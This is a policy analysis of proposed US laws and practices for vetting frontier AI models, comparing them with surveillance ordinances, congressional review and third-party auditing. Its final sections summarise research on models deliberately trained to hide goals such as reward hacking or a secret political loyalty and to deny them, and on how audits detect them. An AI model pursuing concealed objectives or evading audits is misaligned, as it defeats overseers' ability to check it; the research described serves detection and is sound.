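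Licensed verifiers would also get unusually broad immunity. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would accept the work, since one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But the immunity would also remove a reason to be careful, so licensing would be the main safeguard against careless verification.

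The immunity would cover only losses from a catastrophe, so it would not protect a verifier if a developer sued it for revealing a trade secret. A researcher without a license would get no protection, even if they found the power-grid flaw before the licensed verifier did.

### How the government could stop a model

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. In the power-grid case, this is the step that could block the release, provided the verifier had examined the model in time.

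After the secretary issues a provisional order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, so the decision could come as late as day 40. The provisional order expires on day 45 unless a final order has replaced it. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time. Willfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

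The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. This is a lower bar than the word "imminent" suggests, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A secretary who wanted to stop a model could probably find that its risk met this definition, and a court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is the title of a critical post on the bill, and it is a fair description because the bill creates the under secretary's position inside a definition and funds it only through a fee to cover the cost of registering developers.

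Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days and a report twice a year on the use of the power, but it would not vote on the orders. The bill would instead limit the executive in advance by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to this year's informal pressure on developers. An administration might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason.

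The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The bill would do almost nothing about the uses that worry O'Keefe, such as a police system that selects suspects on its own.

### The bills of late 2026

By December preemption was out of favor. The July bill had dropped the three-year override but still barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in matters such as auditing and incident reporting. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* interprets this as applying to future state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws from California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, so the clause might have blocked Illinois from requiring outside evaluation. Trahan has since produced a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. According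 to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three serious bills now before Congress, including this one, overrides stronger state laws. They describe the revised act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. On 3 December Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would carry out the evaluations. In the power-grid case, the company could not release the model until the government agreed.

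The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts therefore differ in what happens when officials do nothing, much as approval and disapproval rules do in Congress. If the Commerce Department fails to act because it is short of staff or its secretary wants to avoid a dispute, a developer could release the model under the FRONTIER Act but not under the MONITOR Act.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators should therefore find the power-grid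 capability before the developer's own staff start using the model.

The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

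In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy promises "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work. Under the draft, the government would do most of this outside review.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Department of Energy | Private verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
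| What must happen before release | The developer joins the program and supplies what the department requests | The developer publishes a report, at the latest on release | The government approves the model | The model passes government tests against federal standards |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | The government, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary |
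| Role of private evaluators | Classified assessments, "to the extent feasible" | Compulsory for the largest developers | They carry out the evaluations | Government staff do the testing |

The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act might have been no faster. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have had a year from the first license to hire a verifier. Even if the department had issued that license on the day its rules were due, the two periods would have taken about 18 months in total.

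### Whether an agency should approve models before release

Critics of pre-approval object that nobody knows what standard models must meet. The Cato Institute made this complaint about the current voluntary system, and some who want stricter oversight share it. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats pressed the administration about its opaque criteria for judging a model's risk to national security, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

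Supporters can fairly reply that a statute would help by making officials explain their decisions. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, publish the order, and prove the case at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A developer would then know why the government had stopped its model. But it might not know beforehand how much risk was too much, because a formula that weighs benefits against catastrophes lets an official reach almost any answer.

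Politics is a more serious worry, because a commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure and a president may have friends and enemies among the AI companies. An official who wants to punish a company under a licensing system can simply delay its license, whereas one who issues an emergency order has to give reasons and eventually defend them in court. Licensing bills therefore need a deadline for decisions and a quick route to court more than the FRONTIER Act does.

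Delay can also be unintentional. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a separate proposal for a pre-release gate, argues that such a gate would have force only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An underfunded gate could let models through unreviewed if a lack of response counts as approval; otherwise, harmless models could wait for months behind dangerous ones.

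Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, objects to fixed rules, arguing that AI changes faster than any law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Freedman favors a competitive market of verifiers who are held accountable for real-world outcomes. But verifiers compete for customers as well as on accuracy, and under the FRONTIER Act their customers would be the companies they examine. Because of the immunity clause, verifiers would also be accountable for outcomes mainly through their licenses. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That favors the approach in the SAFE AI Act, at least while there are so few developers.

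Sponsors of the new bills argue mainly that developers have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own systems. Jacobs says that no industry gets to police itself, and Maloy thinks developers should show that they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used. These are good reasons for outside evaluation, but they don't by themselves show that a company must wait for permission to release a model, because an outsider could also examine it in its first weeks on the market.

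A better argument for waiting is that some releases can't be undone. An emergency order can shut down a chatbot within hours if it runs on its developer's servers, but once the developer has published the weights, anyone can keep running a copy. The July FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. For open weights, only a check before release can prevent misuse. A hosted model can also do a lot of damage before anyone shuts it down, particularly if the danger is a cyberattack. Still, because hosted models are easier to withdraw, one compromise would be to require approval before developers publish the weights of a powerful model, but only notice before they launch a hosted service. None of the three bills seems to adopt this approach.

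Approval at release also leaves out internal deployment, which the SAFE AI Act's tests would cover. Those tests would be the most intrusive part of any of these bills, because developers constantly try out new versions internally and officials would have to decide which ones count as deployed.

### Prospects

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting their own bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm), and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

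Industry opposition is not uniform. OpenAI has endorsed the independent audits that the FRONTIER Act would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that already pays for outside assessments has an interest in a law that requires its competitors to do the same.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with one month left in the term, so he is presumably aiming for the next Congress. Even then, Democrats will need votes from outside their party to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

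## How legislatures and governments have performed as reviewers

No legislature appears to have voted yet on whether a developer may release a particular frontier model. The closest precedents for O'Keefe's scheme are the surveillance ordinances that more than 20 American cities and counties have passed since 2016. Nearly all of these require the police to get their elected council's approval before acquiring tools such as license plate readers. Congress has reviewed arms sales and regulations for decades, but mostly under rules that let the executive go ahead unless Congress objects.

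### How a surveillance ordinance works

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote a model bill for these ordinances. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* describes the procedure. The police department writes an impact report on how the technology could affect civil rights and how the department would limit the harm. It also drafts a use policy, which sets binding rules on what officers may use the technology for, who can see the data and how long the department keeps it. After public comment and a hearing, the council votes. If it approves the technology, the department must report every year on how it used the technology, what the technology cost, who it shared data with and whether anyone complained. The council can then change the policy or withdraw its approval.

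Cities copied only part of the model. According to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, almost all the ordinances require a vote by elected officials, but only some let people sue over violations. Just three let courts exclude evidence that police gathered in violation of the ordinance.

In a few cities an advisory board studies each proposal before the council does, much as O'Keefe's congressional research office would. The work is heavy for volunteers. A member of San Diego's board told Courthouse News that the reviews sometimes took up to 100 hours a month.

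The model bill also requires police to stop using technology they already own if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the paperwork. None of the four cities that Southerland studied (Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco) adopted this rule. San Francisco's police department listed 44 surveillance technologies, and by early 2022 only two had an approved policy. Officers could keep using the others while they waited for approval, so delays in reviewing existing equipment favored the police.

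### Few refusals, many amendments

Councils very rarely reject proposals to use surveillance technology. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), an advocacy fact sheet, covers seven jurisdictions up to January 2022. Their governing bodies had permanently rejected one proposal, sent several back for more work, and never ordered anyone to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions had about ten policies each. Roughly one in 190 was therefore permanently rejected, although this count mixes policies with types of technology.

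Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies by September 2021 and rejected none, according to Southerland. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists the later groups of technologies as approved too.

Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, checked whether local governments were using their laws. Seven were, four were not, two had laws too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what Nashville had done. The inactive places tended to be smaller, so they may have had nothing to review. Fidler concluded that the procedures showed promise and that most cities were following them, though it is easier to hold reviews than to change what the police do.

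Reviews can have an effect even when they rarely end in refusal, because officials who expect a refusal may never ask. A count of refusals would also leave out proposals withdrawn during review, as happened in Oakland and Seattle. Oakland's Chamber of Commerce offered a $75,000 grant for cameras on private property in Chinatown, which would have shared footage with the police. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission indicated that it couldn't recommend the grant, its backers withdrew it, and the city put the money into street lighting. Seattle's mayor dropped a proposed gunshot locator in May 2024, after the public had commented but before the council voted. The city's register doesn't give the reason.

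More often, reviewers got changes to the rules. Oakland's commission approved a drone policy on the condition that the city buy only a drone with the capabilities the policy allowed. The commission also made the police give written notice whenever they used live-stream cameras to watch constitutionally protected activity.

Oakland's most important change began in 2020, when the commission was reviewing a crime analysis tool and discovered that the tool could do predictive policing, which means forecasting where crime will happen or who will commit it. The commission proposed a general ban, and in January 2021 the council outlawed both predictive policing and biometric surveillance. This is good evidence for O'Keefe's view that examining a specific system can reveal problems lawmakers wouldn't have thought to write a rule about.

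Seattle's review of license plate readers achieved less. The readers scanned about 37,000 plates in a day. The city's advisory group asked the council to restrict them to criminal investigations and to halve the time that police could keep the data, from 90 days to 45. The final policy restricted access to specific investigations but kept the 90 days. A new state law will go further than the advisory group's request and reduce the limit to 21 days, according to Barnett in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*.

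Few members of the public took part in Seattle's reviews. Southerland reports an average of nine commenters per technology, and the approved document on license plate readers for police patrols ran to 353 pages. Expert advice could also fail to reach the council. Security researcher Cynthia Spiess told the South Seattle Emerald (2023) that the city's chief technology officer had left all of the advisory group's recommendations out of a letter to the council, on the grounds that existing policies or reports already dealt with them. Only one council member raised the omission.

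### When the police ignored the rules

Seattle first required council approval for surveillance technology in 2013. The police nevertheless secretly acquired Geofeedia, software that monitored social media posts and located the people who wrote them. The council learned of it only after journalists exposed it in 2016, and passed a stronger ordinance the following year. A detective later used Clearview AI's facial recognition without approval, and was reprimanded after a resident's public records request revealed it.

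Oakland police failed to audit their license plate readers regularly, document requests for the data, or give the council annual reports. They kept the data for two years, although the commission found that officers made most of their searches within 48 hours. The commission also found only one case in which the readers had been instrumental in solving a crime. In February 2021 it recommended a two-year ban. The police kept using the readers, and Brian Hofer of the advocacy group Secure Justice sued the city.

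The California fact sheet, published a few months after that lawsuit, treats the lack of disciplinary action as a sign that staff were complying. Oakland's record suggests instead that nobody was punishing violations. The police would have had a reason to write their reports if approval had lapsed automatically when one was overdue.

Oakland's reports now arrive, though not always promptly. In February 2026, the meeting papers of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) still included the police report on gunshot detectors covering 2024. By June, according to the commission's draft minutes, members had reviewed the license plate report covering 2025.

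### What auditors found after Seattle approved its cameras

In October 2024 Seattle's council approved police cameras and a Real Time Crime Center, where officers watch live footage and search recordings. The city's own advisory group had urged it not to approve the cameras. The council attached a condition that it would evaluate the pilot's results, according to the Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025).

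The center opened in April 2025 with 62 police cameras, according to the Seattle Mayor's Office (2026). It now has access to more than 500, including traffic cameras and private cameras whose owners have volunteered their footage. Its software can also search for objects and clothing, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as returning a pigeon when police tested it by searching for someone in a gray shirt and gray pants.

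In March 2026, Mayor Katie Wilson paused the expansion of the cameras and asked New York University's Policing Project to audit how the city handled privacy and data. The auditors made 19 recommendations, Barnett reports. They found that the official policy let the center help with "serious and violent" crimes, which the police interpreted to include misdemeanors of all kinds. The police also kept footage for only five days unless they needed it for an investigation, but this limit was unwritten, and they could have extended it to 30 days without changing any policy. A council member could not have learned how the police interpreted the policy by reading it, and the auditors had to ask them.

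The auditors called the evidence that the cameras deter or solve crimes "thin". The police had claimed that officers were three times as likely to arrest a suspect when the center helped, but they counted any action by an analyst as help, even checking a camera that showed nothing useful.

O'Keefe wants lawmakers to restrain an executive that is eager to use AI. In Seattle, the mayor wanted to wait, but two council members, Rob Saka and Bob Kettle, pressed her to switch on more cameras for the World Cup. They might have been right about the security risk, but their enthusiasm shows that a legislature isn't always more cautious than the executive.

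### Arms sales and regulations in Congress

A major arms sale can go ahead unless Congress blocks it with a joint resolution of disapproval. The president must notify Congress, usually 30 days in advance, or 15 for sales to NATO members and some other close allies. Up to 2025, no joint resolution had stopped a sale.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when it voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and 66 senators voted to override the veto, one too few. Reagan had meanwhile removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the deal, so the opposition changed the sale without stopping it. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes.

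Members of Congress probably have more influence before the formal notice, when senior members of the foreign affairs committees can ask the State Department to delay a sale. The department usually waits, but no law requires it to.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress, with any cost-benefit analysis, before the rules take effect, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Congress can then overturn a rule by joint resolution. By 11 December 2025 it had overturned 42 rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025), out of the tens of thousands agencies had issued. More than half of the 42 were overturned in 2025.

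Trump signed 38 of the resolutions that repealed rules under the Congressional Review Act. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists another 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed. Congress has never repealed a rule under the act without the president's agreement. Presidents rarely want to repeal their own administration's rules, so the act mostly helps a new president and Congress undo what the last administration did.

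If Congress reviewed government AI the way it reviews rules under the Congressional Review Act, it could probably stop a system only after the president who wanted it had left office. Even then, it would need a generous reading of the deadline, because the act normally gives lawmakers 60 legislative days. The act has proved flexible when Congress and the president want the same result. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* describes how the Trump administration has got around the deadline by submitting Biden-era decisions as rules, so that Congress could overturn them.

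### The office that advised Congress on technology

Congress created its own technical reviewer, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives divided equally between the parties. The office produced about 750 reports, and in its last years it had roughly 140 full-time staff and an annual budget of just over $20 million. It usually set out options and left members to choose among them.

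Some of the Office of Technology Assessment's work resembled the evaluation of AI systems. In 1988 it examined the software for Reagan's proposed missile defense and judged that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Nobody could have tested the software under those conditions. The office's 1983 review of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from doing so.

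Members of Congress complained that the Office of Technology Assessment was slow. A full study could take more than a year, by which time Congress might already have voted. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, they cut Congress's own spending, and the office closed in September 1995.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reopening it would mainly take money. In 2019 House appropriators approved $6 million for a restart, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that year and now does some of the work the closed office did. A majority that disliked the findings of O'Keefe's congressional research office could also close it by cutting its budget.

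### How the executive reviewed models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company declined to release it publicly. Ticong (2026) reported in *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* that by early May the Trump administration was considering a federal review of such models before launch, possibly without the power to block their release. Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework.

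Ten days later the Commerce Department applied national security export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict what companies send abroad, but they also cover "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Kahn (2026) reported that the order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access, wherever they were. According to DW, this included the company's foreign employees. Anthropic found the order too complicated to enforce user by user, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

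The government's reasons were unclear. The Cato Institute writes that another private company had made claims about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It says the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and that the officials had assured the company the model was safe.

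Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It withdrew the controls completely on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that controlled technology reaches people who shouldn't have it. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

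The episode lasted 18 days and changed the product. According to the Cato Institute, Fable returned with new guardrails and routed more requests to weaker models, though nobody had published a test it had to pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a different process, with no export order. The limited launch, which Altman called "bad news", began on 26 June. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, as Center for American Progress recounts. The administration could say that OpenAI had agreed voluntarily, but the company had just seen its competitor's models become unavailable for two weeks.

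Officials defended the process mostly by describing its aims. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune that the department had protected America's security and its lead in AI. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A better defense is that Congress had passed no law for such cases and export controls were available immediately. Even the Center for American Progress, which opposes the system, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

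The center worries that a secret process could let the government favor one party, for example by making the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" that gets a new model before an election while denying its Democratic counterpart that status. The Cato Institute usually opposes pre-approval, but it considers the informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a statute would require public reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic also wants a statutory process. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

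In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call the export order a "kill switch". They argue that any new AI law would achieve little if the executive could still bypass it with export controls. They propose licenses that would be based on independent audits and count as approved after a set time, as in government reviews of mergers.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

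The cities that passed surveillance ordinances were presumably more worried about surveillance than most, but their councils still approved almost every proposal. Congress would probably not reject AI systems much more often, unless the filibuster or a partisan dispute blocked approval. Most of the benefit of review would probably come from amendments, disclosure, and proposals that agencies decided not to make.

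In their early years, councils mostly reviewed tools that the police already used. Southerland suggests that approving such a tool may be easier than stopping the police from acquiring a new one. O'Keefe's ban would avoid this problem because lawmakers would vote before an agency came to depend on the system.

It is also hard to tell how much effect the ordinances had. One speaker at an Oakland meeting credited the city's ordinance with reducing the use of cell site simulators, which track phones by imitating a cell tower, from dozens of times in 2007 to three times since it passed. But Fidler notes that federal courts also came to require warrants for these devices. Neither Fidler nor Southerland compared similar cities with and without an ordinance, as a convincing study would.

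The executive's interventions are even weaker evidence of whether Congress would do better. There were only two, both by the same administration, and they concerned commercial releases, whereas the councils reviewed the government's own tools. The comparison does show how much the two kinds of review can differ in speed. Seattle passed its ordinance in 2017 and was still reviewing the last technologies on its original list in 2023, by which time a frontier developer would have replaced its model several times.

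## Experiments on auditors' independence and access

The evidence on independent evaluation is better than the evidence on surveillance ordinances because researchers have tested two claims in controlled experiments. The first is that auditors bias their reports in favor of the companies that pay them, and the second is that evaluators with limited access miss important problems. The first claim has stronger support, although the evidence comes from factories in India.

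### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Most of these factories choose and pay a private auditor themselves. As safeguards, the rules barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors for filing false reports.

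Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers spent two years testing a different system on 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. A lottery put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

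- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

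Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect anyone to check. The auditors had reported about 16 percent of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 44 percent above it. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors who invent readings presumably choose ones low enough to pass but not so low that they look implausible.

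The new system cut the gap between auditors' and engineers' findings from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false passes fell by roughly 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but this result is less impressive than the one on honesty. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants also strongly influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

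The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for being slightly over the limit, but it took such steps in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The same is probably true of reports by AI evaluators, who have no legal power of their own.

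The trial does not prove that payment by the client causes false reports, because the researchers changed four things at once. Reported pollution jumped under the new system at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus may have contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the client. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

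### How much of this carries over to AI

Audits of algorithms have the same conflict of interest. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), most third-party audits of algorithms come from organizations that the audited party pays. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditing to move away from this arrangement before the industry grows much further, and they would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

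Central payment would be the easiest of the Gujarat reforms to copy. A regulator could charge each developer a fee and use the fees to pay the evaluators.

Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the trial, all taking the same standard measurements, so it didn't matter much which firm went to which plant. There are about five frontier developers, and the few organizations able to evaluate them specialize in different things. A lottery might send experts on deceptive behavior to judge whether a model can design a pathogen. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work. For markets like that, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years.

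Having so few clients also makes an evaluator more dependent on each one. An auditor in Gujarat who lost a client could look for another among hundreds of factories, but an evaluator who offends one of five developers may lose a fifth of the market. On the other hand, everyone in a small market knows everyone's reputation, which gives evaluators a reason to be careful. Duflo and colleagues consider this argument but point out that, without regulatory oversight, even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable.

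The repeat checks depended on a measurement that comes out roughly the same when a second person takes it, which AI evaluation mostly lacks. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of results from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw bad behavior out of another, and further models score the result from 1 to 10. They looked at reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround when a coding task was impossible. For one pair of models, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model could read records of the other model's earlier tests. For another pair, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditing model had real software to base its scenarios on.

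The models under test were the same throughout, so two honest evaluators could report very different scores for the same model. A bonus for matching the second evaluator's score would mainly reward guessing how that evaluator had set up the test.

Some parts of an AI audit are nearly as easy to repeat as a pollution reading. A second evaluator can check whether a company kept the logs it promised, ran the tests listed in its safety framework, or switched on monitoring for every copy of a model. A scheme like Gujarat's could start with these checks.

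### The argument for deeper access

In 2021, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) called this claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models consisted almost entirely of sending prompts and reading replies.

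Grey-box access, a term from software testing, falls between black-box and white-box access. It gives the evaluator some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues introduced the term outside-the-box access for access to information beyond the model itself, including its training data, its documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

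Their basic objection to black-box testing is that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. The evaluator has to guess which inputs will cause problems, and may never type the phrase that triggers a hidden behavior. An evaluator also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may be safe, or a filter may have blocked its answer, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

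With white-box access, an evaluator can calculate which small changes to a prompt would most affect the reply, and use this to search for failures systematically. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a dangerous ability comes back after safety training seemed to remove it. With access to the training data, the evaluator can trace where a bias came from.

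Giving evaluators more access could make the model's weights more likely to leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run any analysis they like through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or having them work in a secure room.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit and examining when evaluators need more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk, and show how the system would behave in practice. But the last advantage depends on the company's honesty, because the company could send an evaluator's questions to a safer model than the one its customers use. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains detectors for a related fraud. In one of its case studies, the auditor has to determine whether a developer reported the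 model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.

Casper and colleagues showed convincingly that deeper access lets evaluators do more, but not how many more flaws they would find. Later experiments have tried to measure that.

### Searching for planted flaws

The usual method is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams different levels of access to a model that had learned to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much access matters, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

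AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found 7 of the 10 behaviors that researchers had planted.

AuditBench is a much larger test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was then trained further not to confess it. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

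The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. White-box tools sometimes helped a little. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. Models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

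The best result, 58 percent, came from a tool that Sheshadri and colleagues class as black-box. A second AI model wrote many varied pieces of raw text, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned in training.

These results are weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than they appear, partly because the study uses "black-box" broadly. Its most successful tool bypasses the chat format, which an ordinary chatbot account usually doesn't allow, so a researcher would need the company's permission to use it. The benchmark also measures only what one fairly small AI agent could do with the white-box tools of early 2026. The agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, where a better investigator might have succeeded.

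Access to training data may matter more than access to weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits largely missed a model's planted loyalty to a politician, while checks of the training data found the examples that had caused it.

For small, simple models, black-box access can be enough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) built 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about them, and planted a flaw in 24 of the models. One, for instance, underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only the predictions it requested. Its description of the model hardly improved when Liu and Yang also let it see the weights. Their earlier study, *Computation,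 not weight access* (2026), had a similar result for networks of up to 38,401 weights.

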